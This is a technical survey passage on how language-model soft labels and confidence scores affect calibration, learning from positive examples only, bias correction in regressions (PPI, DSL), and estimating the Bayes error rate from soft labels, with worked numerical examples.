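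If the other classes all get the same probability, this is label smoothing with a strength that varies by item. It can represent how unsure the model is, but not that a rating of 65 is more plausible than a rating of 5.

Averaged over nine datasets, the calibration error fell from 0.403 for GPT-5-nano to 0.228 for BERT. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and whether the rating was close enough, fell from 0.376 to 0.248. The calibration error fell most on politeness, from 0.365 to 0.106. On hate speech it was still 0.468 after training. According to the paper's text, the Brier score got worse on sentences from the minutes of the US Federal Reserve's policy committee, but the paper's table shows it improving from 0.351 to 0.265.

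The average Brier score of 0.248 is barely better than the 0.25 that always stating 50% would give on any dataset. Simple recalibration with an S-shaped curve fitted to human labels did much better, giving GPT-5-nano an average calibration error of 0.023 and a Brier score of 0.161. Distillation, however, needs no human labels. The comparison also did not include a BERT trained with the same confidence on every item, so the language model's confidence may have contributed little to the improvement.

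### Learning from positive examples alone

Inaccurate probabilities do more damage in methods that treat them as exact posteriors. Ishida, Niu and Sugiyama (2017), in *Binary Classification from Positive-Confidence Data*, train a classifier without negative examples. One of their motivating cases is a company that has data on its own customers but not on its rivals'. Each positive example comes with a confidence $r(x) = P(+ \mid x)$, the probability that an item like it is positive.

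If five similar items each have a probability of 0.8 of being positive, then on average four are positive and one is negative. The training data contain only the four, so each has to stand in for a quarter of a negative item. In general,

$$P(x, -) = \frac{1-r(x)}{r(x)}\,P(x, +),$$

which follows directly from the definition of $r$. The method therefore minimizes

$$\sum_i \left[\ell_+(x_i) + \frac{1-r_i}{r_i}\,\ell_-(x_i)\right],$$

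where $\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$ are the classifier's losses if the item were positive or negative. The more obvious weights of $r$ and $1-r$ would be wrong here. They are right for a sample of all items, but a sample of positive items contains too few of the items with a low $r$.

If a language model gives 0.95 for an item whose true probability is 0.80, the weight on the negative term falls nearly fivefold, from 0.25 to 0.053. In ordinary soft-label training, the same error would distort the balance between the two labels equally on this item, but the data would also include clearly negative items. Here the weights are the only source of information about the negative class. Small errors matter even more at the low end, where giving 0.02 instead of 0.04 raises the weight from 24 to 49.

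When Ishida and colleagues used exact confidences on artificial data, the method was about as accurate as training on both classes in three of four setups. On photographs, where another neural network supplied the confidences, it was 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate when separating airplanes from nine other categories. Some of that gap may come from the method itself rather than wrong confidences. They also tried to keep the network from giving probabilities very close to 0 or 1, which they considered unsuitable as confidences.

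The method tolerates random errors fairly well. In one setup, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the exact confidences reduced accuracy from about 90% to 86%. But that noise averaged zero, whereas an over-concentrated language model raises nearly every confidence that is already above one half. *Binary Classification from Positive Data with Skewed Confidence* (2020) addresses such systematic errors, using the example of a person who underreports drowsiness out of embarrassment.

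Asking for comparisons can remove some systematic errors, such as those that shift both probabilities by the same amount. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (Wang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2026) describes a method that needs only the difference between two items' probabilities of being positive and the overall share of positives. If a model writes 0.95 and 0.70 when the true values are 0.80 and 0.55, the difference of 0.25 is still right. Over-concentration, however, shifts probabilities by different amounts. For example, doubling the log-odds turns 0.80 and 0.60 into 0.94 and 0.69, so the difference grows from 20 points to 25.

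### Why accurate labels can bias a regression

A regression estimates how an outcome varies with other variables, called covariates. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether toxic comments are more common on forum B than on forum A. According to human labels, 20% of comments on A and 30% of those on B are toxic. A language model labels the comments with 90% accuracy on both forums, and yet its estimate of the difference depends on which mistakes it makes:

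| Labels | Forum A | Forum B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 20% | 30% | +10 points |
| Model, same error rates on both forums | 26% | 34% | +8 points |
| Model, different errors on each forum | 30% | 20% | −10 points |

In the middle row, the model misses 10% of the toxic comments and wrongly flags 10% of the others, which shrinks the difference. In the last row, the model is as accurate as before but reverses the result, because all its mistakes on A are false alarms and all its mistakes on B are misses. This could be because users of A swear in a friendly way and users of B are hostile but polite.

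Let $X$ be the table of covariates, $Y$ the human labels and $g$ the model's labels, hard or soft. Using $g$ in place of $Y$ changes the estimated coefficients by

$$(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top (g - Y),$$

which is what the researcher would get by regressing the model's errors on the covariates. The coefficients are right only if the errors are unrelated to the covariates. Calibration over the whole dataset does not guarantee this, since giving every comment the base rate is perfectly calibrated but makes the estimated difference between the forums zero.

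Discarding low-confidence labels can make the bias worse. Wang and colleagues measured how the tone of the Federal Reserve minutes varied with inflation, using roughly 4,000 sentences from 2018 to 2020 labeled by whether they favored tighter or looser policy. The coefficient was 0.086 with human labels, 0.048 with GPT-5-nano's labels, and 0.026 with only the GPT-5-nano labels that had a stated confidence above 90. Some of the drop from 0.048 to 0.026 may come from using a different set of sentences, since the researchers did not apply the same filter to the human labels.

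### The corrected outcome

The bias can be removed with human labels on a random sample of the texts. The method starts from a simple identity, in which each human label equals the model's label plus the model's error:

$$Y_i = g_i + (Y_i - g_i).$$

The researcher knows $g_i$ for every text but knows the error only for the texts that people labeled. Let $p_i$ be the probability that text $i$ enters the human sample, and let $R_i$ be 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. The corrected outcome is

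$$\tilde Y_i = g_i + \frac{R_i}{p_i}\,(Y_i - g_i).$$

Because $R_i$ equals 1 with probability $p_i$, the average of $R_i/p_i$ over possible samples is 1. The average of $\tilde Y_i$ is therefore $g_i + Y_i - g_i = Y_i$, regardless of the model's output. Regression coefficients are weighted sums of the outcomes, so a regression with $\tilde Y$ as the outcome gives, on average, the same coefficients as one with human labels for every text.

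Suppose each forum has 1,000 comments and people label a random 100 from each, so $p_i$ is 0.1. In the worst case above, the model flags 300 comments on forum A. People find an average of 10 false alarms in the sample, and each changes the total by $10 \times (0 - 1) = -10$. The corrected total is $300 - 100 = 200$, or 20%. On forum B, people find an average of 10 missed comments, which add 100 to the model's 200 and give 30%. A single corrected outcome can look strange, since a false alarm in the sample gets a value of −9, but only the averages matter.

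With these numbers, the corrected difference between the forums has a standard error of 4.0 points, compared with 5.8 points using the 200 human labels alone. Reaching 4.0 points with only human labels would take nearly twice as many. So even a model that gets the direction of the difference wrong can save a good deal of human labeling.

Two methods use this formula. Prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) can use the model's output directly as $g$. Design-based supervised learning (Egami and colleagues, 2023) first uses the human sample to learn a better prediction from the model's output and the covariates. It splits the texts into groups and predicts the labels in each group with a rule fitted to the other groups, to avoid using a text's own human label to predict that label.

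### Soft against hard labels after correction

Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, tested whether soft labels improve these regressions. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for the probability that each category was correct, with no reasoning beforehand. The models therefore stated their confidence in each category, not its share of human labels. The hard label was the category with the highest probability, so both labels in each comparison came from the same model answer.

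The three datasets were:

- BABE, with 3,575 news sentences labeled as factual, mixed or opinion, to compare left- and right-leaning outlets with centrist ones;
- Measuring Hate Speech, with 2,974 comments, to compare Twitter and YouTube with Reddit;
- the Crowd Counting Consortium's data, with 4,271 protest events of four types, to compare years and US regions.

In each dataset the outcome was a single human category, the most common vote in the first two. Wang and Li revealed the human labels of a random sample, estimated the coefficients, and repeated this 2,000 times. Each sample contained 100 sentences with five votes each, 300 comments or 450 events, depending on the dataset. The table shows the typical coefficient error in percentage points for the last two datasets, with soft labels before the slash and hard labels after. "PPI" uses the model's output directly, and "DSL" learns a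 prediction first.

| Dataset and model | No correction | PPI | DSL | Human sample only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Luna | 4.62 / 4.86 | 5.78 / 5.99 | 4.81 / 4.86 | 5.23 |
| Hate speech, Sonnet 5 | 5.16 / 5.51 | 4.84 / 5.67 | 4.66 / 4.81 | 5.23 |
| Hate speech, Qwen | 3.84 / 3.26 | 5.62 / 6.25 | 4.78 / 4.81 | 5.23 |
| Protests, Luna | 3.80 / 3.98 | 4.40 / 5.21 | 4.12 / 4.26 | 5.19 |
| Protests, Sonnet 5 | 3.46 / 3.47 | 4.38 / 5.34 | 4.09 / 4.26 | 5.19 |
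| Protests, Qwen | 4.06 / 3.41 | 4.53 / 5.40 | 4.30 / 4.40 | 5.19 |

Before correction, soft labels had a lower error than hard labels in only five of the nine combinations of model and dataset, and Qwen's hard labels did better on every dataset. After correction, soft labels had the lower error in all nine, by 3.4 to 20.8% with PPI and by 0.6 to 4.1% with DSL. On the news sentences, the DSL errors were 10.4 to 11.3 points with soft labels and 10.8 to 11.5 with hard ones, compared with 12.35 for the human sample alone.

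Soft labels help more with PPI than with DSL mainly because PPI uses the labels directly as predictions. If the model's "yes" labels are right 75% of the time, PPI still uses a prediction of 1, while DSL learns to predict 0.75. In a simulation, Wang and Li replaced every hard label with the same soft pattern, 0.70 for the chosen category and 0.15 for each of the other two, which adds no information about individual items. This reduced the PPI error from 4.47 to 3.86 points, compared with 3.69 for informative soft labels. With DSL, the uninformative soft labels and the hard labels gave identical results. Most of the gain with PPI therefore came from making the labels less extreme, as in label smoothing, so the DSL figures better measure what the model's item-by-item probabilities add.

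That contribution is small but useful. DSL with soft labels matched the precision of DSL with hard labels using 6 to 12% fewer human judgments at 100 labeled news sentences, and 7 to 11% fewer labeled events at 200 events. With 150 hate-speech comments, the reduction was 5.7% for Sonnet 5, 1.5% for Qwen and about zero for Luna. With fewer comments, Luna's soft labels did slightly worse than its hard ones. Luna gave its top category a probability of at least 0.95 on 88% of the comments, compared with 6% for Sonnet 5, so its soft labels were nearly the same as hard labels. Using the logarithms of the probability ratios, which spread out values such as 0.95 and 0.999, reduced Luna's error but did not help with the other two models.

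### When correction increases the error

However, in five of the table's six rows, uncorrected soft labels had a lower error than soft labels corrected with DSL. On the hate-speech comments, PPI did worse than ignoring the language model for two of the three models. Correction removes the bias but adds noise, because it estimates the model's errors from a few hundred texts.

The noise shrinks as people label more texts, but the bias of an uncorrected regression does not. With 450 labeled comments instead of 300, DSL with soft labels had an error of 3.7 to 3.8 points for all three models, below every uncorrected soft-label result on that dataset. Wang and Li could measure the uncorrected bias because they had human labels for every text, but a researcher with only a small human sample can't tell whether it is small. With DSL, the 95% confidence intervals contained the right coefficient 93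 to 95% of the time on average.

Part of the bias in an uncorrected regression can come from using vote shares when the outcome is defined as a majority label. If 50% of people would call one comment toxic and 60% would call another toxic, the vote shares differ by 10 points. But the chance that a majority of five annotators calls the comment toxic rises from 50% to 68%, a difference of 18 points. So even perfect vote shares would give the wrong coefficients for a regression about majority labels.

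In Wang and Li's simulations with random model errors, the accuracy of uncorrected soft and hard labels depended heavily on how the outcome was defined. When the model's top category matched the most likely human one 80% of the time and the outcome was a single annotator's vote, soft labels had an error of 0.7 points and hard labels 14.6. When the outcome was the most common of five votes, the errors were 7.0 and 8.1. With a less accurate model and the same five-vote outcome, hard labels had the smaller error, 2.5 points compared with 8.8 for soft labels. So neither kind of label is always better without correction.

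### What the correction requires

The corrected outcome does not require calibrated probabilities, because the model's prediction cancels out on average. If a model's probabilities are all 20 points too high, the correction uses the human-labeled sample to estimate that excess and subtract it. Bad predictions make the estimate noisier but not biased. The noise is low when the gap between $Y_i$ and $g_i$ varies little from text to text. When the outcome is the majority label, soft labels reduce this variation if the model is less confident on the texts it gets wrong.

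The method moves the strict requirements to the human sample instead. Every text must have a known chance, above zero, of entering the sample. These chances can differ, so the researcher can sample more of the texts on which the model is unsure, provided the formula uses the correct $p_i$. Labels that happen to be available, such as those on user-reported comments, do not qualify, because nobody knows how likely each comment was to be reported.

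Labeling only easy texts is just as harmful. If people in the forum example had checked only comments that the model always labels correctly, they would have found no errors, and the corrected estimate would still have had the wrong sign.

The sampled labels must also measure the outcome the researcher cares about. One vote from a randomly chosen annotator on each sampled text is enough for a regression about vote shares, because that vote equals the vote share on average, but a regression about majority labels needs the full panel's votes on each sampled text. The correction ties the coefficients to these annotators' labels, so it can't remove mistakes or prejudices that the annotators share.

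## Estimating the lowest achievable error rate from soft labels

If 60% of people consider a comment toxic and 40% don't, the best a classifier can do at predicting the next annotator's answer is to say "yes" and be wrong 40% of the time. The Bayes error is the average of this unavoidable error over all items, so it is the lowest error rate any classifier could reach.

Suppose the best classifier on a benchmark is wrong 24% of the time. If the Bayes error is 23%, a better classifier could lower the error rate by at most 1 percentage point, but if it is 6%, by as much as 18. An error rate clearly below the estimated Bayes error may mean that the classifier saw the test answers during training or that the estimate is wrong.

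### From soft labels to an error rate

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the label of item $i$ is "yes". A classifier that answers "yes" is wrong with probability $1-p_i$, and one that answers "no" is wrong with probability $p_i$. The better answer is therefore wrong with probability $\min(p_i, 1-p_i)$. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimate the Bayes error by averaging this over $n$ items:

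$$\hat R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(p_i,\,1-p_i).$$

With more than two labels, each term becomes 1 minus the probability of the most likely label. If the probabilities are exact and the items are a random sample, an estimate from 1,000 items has at least a 95% chance of being within 2.2 percentage points of the true value. The formula uses only the probabilities, so a hospital could apply it to doctors' confidence in their diagnoses without storing patients' records.

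The formula is very sensitive to overconfidence, as three comments show:

| Probability of "toxic" | Comment 1 | Comment 2 | Comment 3 | Estimated Bayes error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True shares | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.233 |
| Overconfident model | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.057 |

The model picks the majority label every time, so checking its accuracy would not reveal the problem with its confidence scores. But estimating the lowest achievable error rate from those scores suggests that the classifier, which is wrong 24% of the time, could improve by 18 percentage points, when it could improve by less than one.

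Ishida and colleagues saw the same effect in small neural networks. They trained the networks on simulated data with a known Bayes error, then put the networks' predicted probabilities into the formula. With hard training labels, the estimates tended to be too low in three of four setups. Networks trained on exact soft labels did not have this problem.

They also derive a version for data that contain only positive examples. It caps the weights $(1-r)/r$ from their training method at 1, averages them, and multiplies the result by the overall share of positives. The cap prevents the enormous weights that a very small $r$ would produce, but overconfidence still makes the estimate too low.

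The lowest achievable error rate also depends on how the benchmark defines its labels. The 0.233 above applies when each label comes from one random annotator. If each label is instead the majority vote of five annotators, the rate for the same comments falls to 0.128, because a majority vote is easier to predict than one person's label.

### The bias from averaging a few votes

Human votes can also make the estimate too low. If three people vote on the 60/40 comment, the smaller side's share of the votes is 0.24 on average instead of 0.40. With five votes it is 0.30, and with 50 it is 0.395. The formula always uses the share of the side with fewer votes in the sample, even when, by chance, that is the side most people would choose.

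Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, prove that with $m$ votes per item the estimate is never too high on average, and that it is too low by at most the average over items of

$$\min\left\{\frac{p(1-p)}{m\,|2p-1|},\ \sqrt{\frac{1.57}{m}}\right\}.$$

With 50 votes, this limit on the bias is 0.001 for an item with a 95/5 split and 0.024 for one with a 60/40 split. The bias therefore shrinks quickly on datasets where people mostly agree.

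They apply the result to CIFAR-10, with the ten categories reduced to animals and everything else. For 10,000 images with about 50 votes each, the new bound on the bias is 0.00276. They calculate that the older bound from Ishida and colleagues is 0.557, which is useless because the Bayes error for two labels can't exceed 0.5. The bound as Ishida and colleagues print it gives 0.415, which is hardly better.

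That figure is somewhat optimistic because it assumes a Bayes error of at most 0.0005, the error rate of a Vision Transformer (a strong image classifier) on the original CIFAR-10 labels. But the votes come from CIFAR-10H, whose annotators disagreed more than that. If the Bayes error for their votes were as high as 0.01, the same formula would allow a bias of 0.014.

Most language datasets have far fewer votes, so the estimate can depend heavily on the correction for small samples. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) estimated the lowest achievable error rate on GoEmotions, which has about 3.4 annotators per comment, after grouping the emotions into seven classes. Raw vote shares gave 0.258, and a method that corrects for small samples gave 0.391. Depending on the estimator, between 38% and 103% of one classifier's errors appeared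 unavoidable. The only conclusion that held in all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about a third of the classifier's errors were unavoidable.

A figure of 103% would mean that the classifier had beaten the best possible error rate. Inoshita treats any such result as a sign that the estimate is wrong, the test labels have leaked, or the classifier and the estimate use different kinds of labels.

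### Votes collected under different conditions

Ishida and colleagues had encountered this problem with CIFAR-10. They grouped the ten categories into two classes in four different ways, and each time the Vision Transformer's error was below the Bayes error estimated from CIFAR-10H votes.

They first suspected that the classifier had overfitted to the test images. They tested it on a version of the test set without images that duplicated training images, and on another made of new images. The classifier's error rose on both, but even on the new images it stayed below the estimate.

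The rest of the difference came from how the images were labeled. CIFAR-10 was built by searching the web for terms such as "frog" and shrinking the images found, so each original label partly reflects what the full-size picture showed. The CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the shrunken images and were less sure what they showed, which raised the estimate above the Bayes error for the original labels.

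When Ishida and colleagues instead scored the classifier against labels drawn at random from the CIFAR-10H votes, its error was equal to the estimate or slightly higher. This comparison is fairer, but it can't detect a leak, because on average no classifier can have an error below the estimate when the test labels come from the same vote shares. It can show how much a classifier could still improve. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures for which they collected new votes, a standard classifier had an error of 3.9%, compared with an estimated minimum of 3.5%.

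The same mismatch can arise with a language model. If the prompt asks what share of US adults would call a comment toxic, but the benchmark's labels come from trained moderators, even perfect answers would give the wrong Bayes error for that benchmark.

### Why calibration is not enough

Calibrating the scores before using the formula does not guarantee an accurate estimate. Ushio and colleagues give an example in which half of the items are certainly "yes" and half are certainly "no", so the Bayes error is 0. A predictor that outputs the base rate of 0.5 for every item is perfectly calibrated, but the formula then gives 0.5, the worst possible value.

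They prove that isotonic regression solves the problem under one condition, which is that the scores put the items in the right order. Formally, each score must equal $f(p_i)$ for some increasing function $f$, which can be unknown. The researcher also needs one label per item, drawn with the true probability $p_i$. Isotonic regression of these labels on the scores gives corrected probabilities, which then go into the formula. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error of the resulting estimate is at most

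$$C\left(\frac{1}{n^{1/3}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

where $C$ is a constant. The first term shrinks slowly, and halving it takes eight times as many items.

A second theorem allows random noise in the scores. If the noise has a standard deviation of at most $\sigma$, the bound gains a term proportional to $\sigma$ that doesn't shrink with more items. For scores that are averages of $m$ votes, $\sigma$ is at most $1/(2\sqrt m)$, or 0.22 for five votes and 0.07 for 50. This theorem also requires the slope of $f$ to stay above some positive number. Overconfident scores can violate that requirement, because they map probabilities such as 0.95 and 0.99 to nearly the same score. In a simulation that multiplied the log-odds by 2.5, isotonic regression still worked well.

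The first theorem has a simple interpretation that follows from how isotonic regression works, though Ushio and colleagues do not mention it. The corrected estimate equals the error rate, on the correcting labels, of the best rule that answers "yes" above some score cutoff. In the earlier example of four equal groups of comments with "yes" shares of 55%, 50%, 65% and 80%, isotonic regression changes the first two shares to 52.5%, and the formula gives 0.375. The best cutoff answers "yes" to everything, which is wrong for 45%, 50%, 35% and 20% of the comments in the four groups, an average of 0.375. If the scores are in the right order, some cutoff on them is the best possible classifier, so its error rate is the Bayes error.

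The cutoff is chosen using the same labels used to measure its error, so small samples give estimates that are too low. In the worst case, where every item has a 50/50 split, the average estimate from 100 labels is about 0.43 instead of the correct 0.50. With 10,000 labels, it is 0.49.

### Results on real data

Ushio and colleagues used CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST, the three parts of ChaosNLI, and 32,829 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. For the papers, the score was the reviewers' average rating and the label was the decision to accept or reject. On both image datasets, estimates from the uncorrected votes were much too high, and isotonic regression lowered them to plausible levels.

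The true Bayes error of these datasets is unknown, so they used FeeBee, a test by Renggli and colleagues (2021). It replaces a known fraction $\rho$ of the labels with coin flips, which changes a Bayes error of $R$ to $\rho/2 + (1-\rho)R$. The true $R$ lies between zero and the error rate of the best known classifier, so the test can penalize estimates outside the possible range.

Isotonic regression was among the best three of ten methods on five of the six datasets, with average penalties between 0.0001 and 0.0031. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, was among the best three on all six, although no theorem yet explains why. Beta calibration, which fits a more flexible curve, had a penalty of 0.088 on Fashion-MNIST. However, FeeBee can't detect a wrong estimate that falls within the possible range. For the ICLR papers, that range extended up to the overall acceptance rate, so the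 very low penalties on those papers are weak evidence.

In the ICLR data, a corrected score can also miss information in the text of the reviews. Ishida and colleagues had earlier used Platt scaling on the ratings and estimated yearly Bayes errors between 6.8% and 9.6%. They assumed that decision-makers accept each paper with a probability that depends only on its average rating. If the review text also influences decisions, a classifier that read the reviews could have a lower error rate than these estimates.

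### Do language model scores keep the order?

Ushio and colleagues mention soft labels from language models as a use for their method, but none of their experiments, including those in the appendix, uses any. Their follow-up paper, *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026), extends the method to two measures that are more informative than the plain error rate when one label is rare. For example, if only 2% of comments are toxic, always answering "no" has an error rate of just 2%. The balanced error rate averages the error rates on toxic and non-toxic comments, while AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks toxic comments above non-toxic ones. The follow-up doesn't use soft labels from language models either, and its real data are again human votes and reviewers' ratings.

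Both papers test what happens when scores put items in the wrong order. In the first paper's simulations without vote noise, the estimates were almost exact when fewer than 2.5% of pairs of items were in the wrong order. In the second paper, the estimates were accurate with 2.4% of pairs reversed but consistently off at 4.85% and above. The second test could detect even small errors because it averaged results over 30 datasets of 10,000 items.

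Language models almost certainly reverse more than 2.5% of pairs. If scores and true shares both followed a normal distribution, staying below that rate would require a correlation of about 0.997 between them. Even a correlation of 0.9, which would be excellent for a language model, would mean that about 14% of pairs are reversed. The small model in Lyu and colleagues' experiments had a correlation far below 0.9, even after correction. Noise in the human ratings lowers the measured correlation, but it is very unlikely to explain the whole gap.

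*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports that 13 language models disagreed with each other much more on texts that divided human coders. This is some evidence that the share of models answering "yes" helps separate contested texts from clear ones, but it doesn't show that the share ranks the contested texts correctly.

Under the cutoff interpretation, reversals matter less than their count suggests, at least for the ordinary error rate. Reversing the order of a 70/30 comment and a 90/10 one does no harm, because "yes" is the best answer to both. The estimate is wrong only if no cutoff separates the comments that most people call toxic from the rest. Each comment on the wrong side of the cutoff adds $|2p-1|$ to the total. If 15% of comments are on the wrong side and their average split is 65/35, the estimate is 4.5 points too high.

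With enough correcting labels, these errors can only raise the estimate. A corrected language model score therefore gives an upper limit on the Bayes error, but this limit is no better than the model's performance as a classifier. If another classifier has a clearly lower error rate on the same kind of labels, and no test labels have leaked, the model's scores do not meet the order condition.

For the same reason, isotonic regression can't repair errors that depend on the item. Ushio and colleagues list such errors as a limitation in their follow-up. These errors are probably the main problem for language models, since a constant offset explained little of the error in Li and colleagues' panel.

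### Round numbers raise the corrected estimate

Models that write out their scores tend to reuse a few round numbers, and this can also raise the estimate. Isotonic regression has to give all items with the same score the same probability, so it replaces their true shares with an average. Because $\min(p, 1-p)$ is concave, its value at that average is at least as high as the average of its values at the true shares. This is an inference from the formula, and none of these papers tests it.

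If a model writes 80% for two comments with true shares of 0.9 and 0.3, both get a corrected probability of 0.6. Each then contributes 0.4 to the estimate, but the correct average is 0.2. If the true shares are 0.95 and 0.70, the average contribution is 0.175 whether or not the comments get the same corrected probability, because the contribution changes linearly with the probability on each side of 0.5. Round numbers therefore distort the estimate only when the model gives the same number to comments with different majority labels. Weighting the possible digits by their token probabilities could separate some of these comments.

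### Which labels to use for the correction

The labels used to correct the scores must be single draws from the distribution that the researcher cares about. Suppose there are many comments of each of the three kinds in the first table, and the scores rank them correctly. If each comment comes with one random annotator's vote, isotonic regression recovers the probabilities 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and the estimate is 0.233. If each comes with the majority label of a large panel instead, every label is "yes", so the corrected probabilities all become 1 and the estimate falls to 0, even though people still disagree.

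Comments can have several votes each, as long as each vote enters the regression separately. Majority labels are appropriate only when the benchmark's answer key consists of majority labels from panels of the same size, because a classifier then has to predict the majority label.

Ishida and colleagues prove that if each item's most popular label is known, the share of random votes that differ from it is an unbiased estimate of the Bayes error, even with one vote per item. That label has to come from a source other than those votes. A researcher could use a language model's label, but the estimate will again be too high if the model picks the less popular label for some items.

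Two human votes per item are enough to check any estimate for yes/no labels. If two random annotators disagree on a fraction $D$ of the items, the concavity argument implies that the Bayes error $R$ satisfies

$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2D}}{2} \le R \le D.$$

For the three comments in the table, $D$ is 0.327, so the Bayes error must be between 0.206 and 0.327. The overconfident model's estimate of 0.057 is far below this range. With two votes on each of 500 items, the standard error of $D$ would be about 0.02, small enough to detect the mistake.
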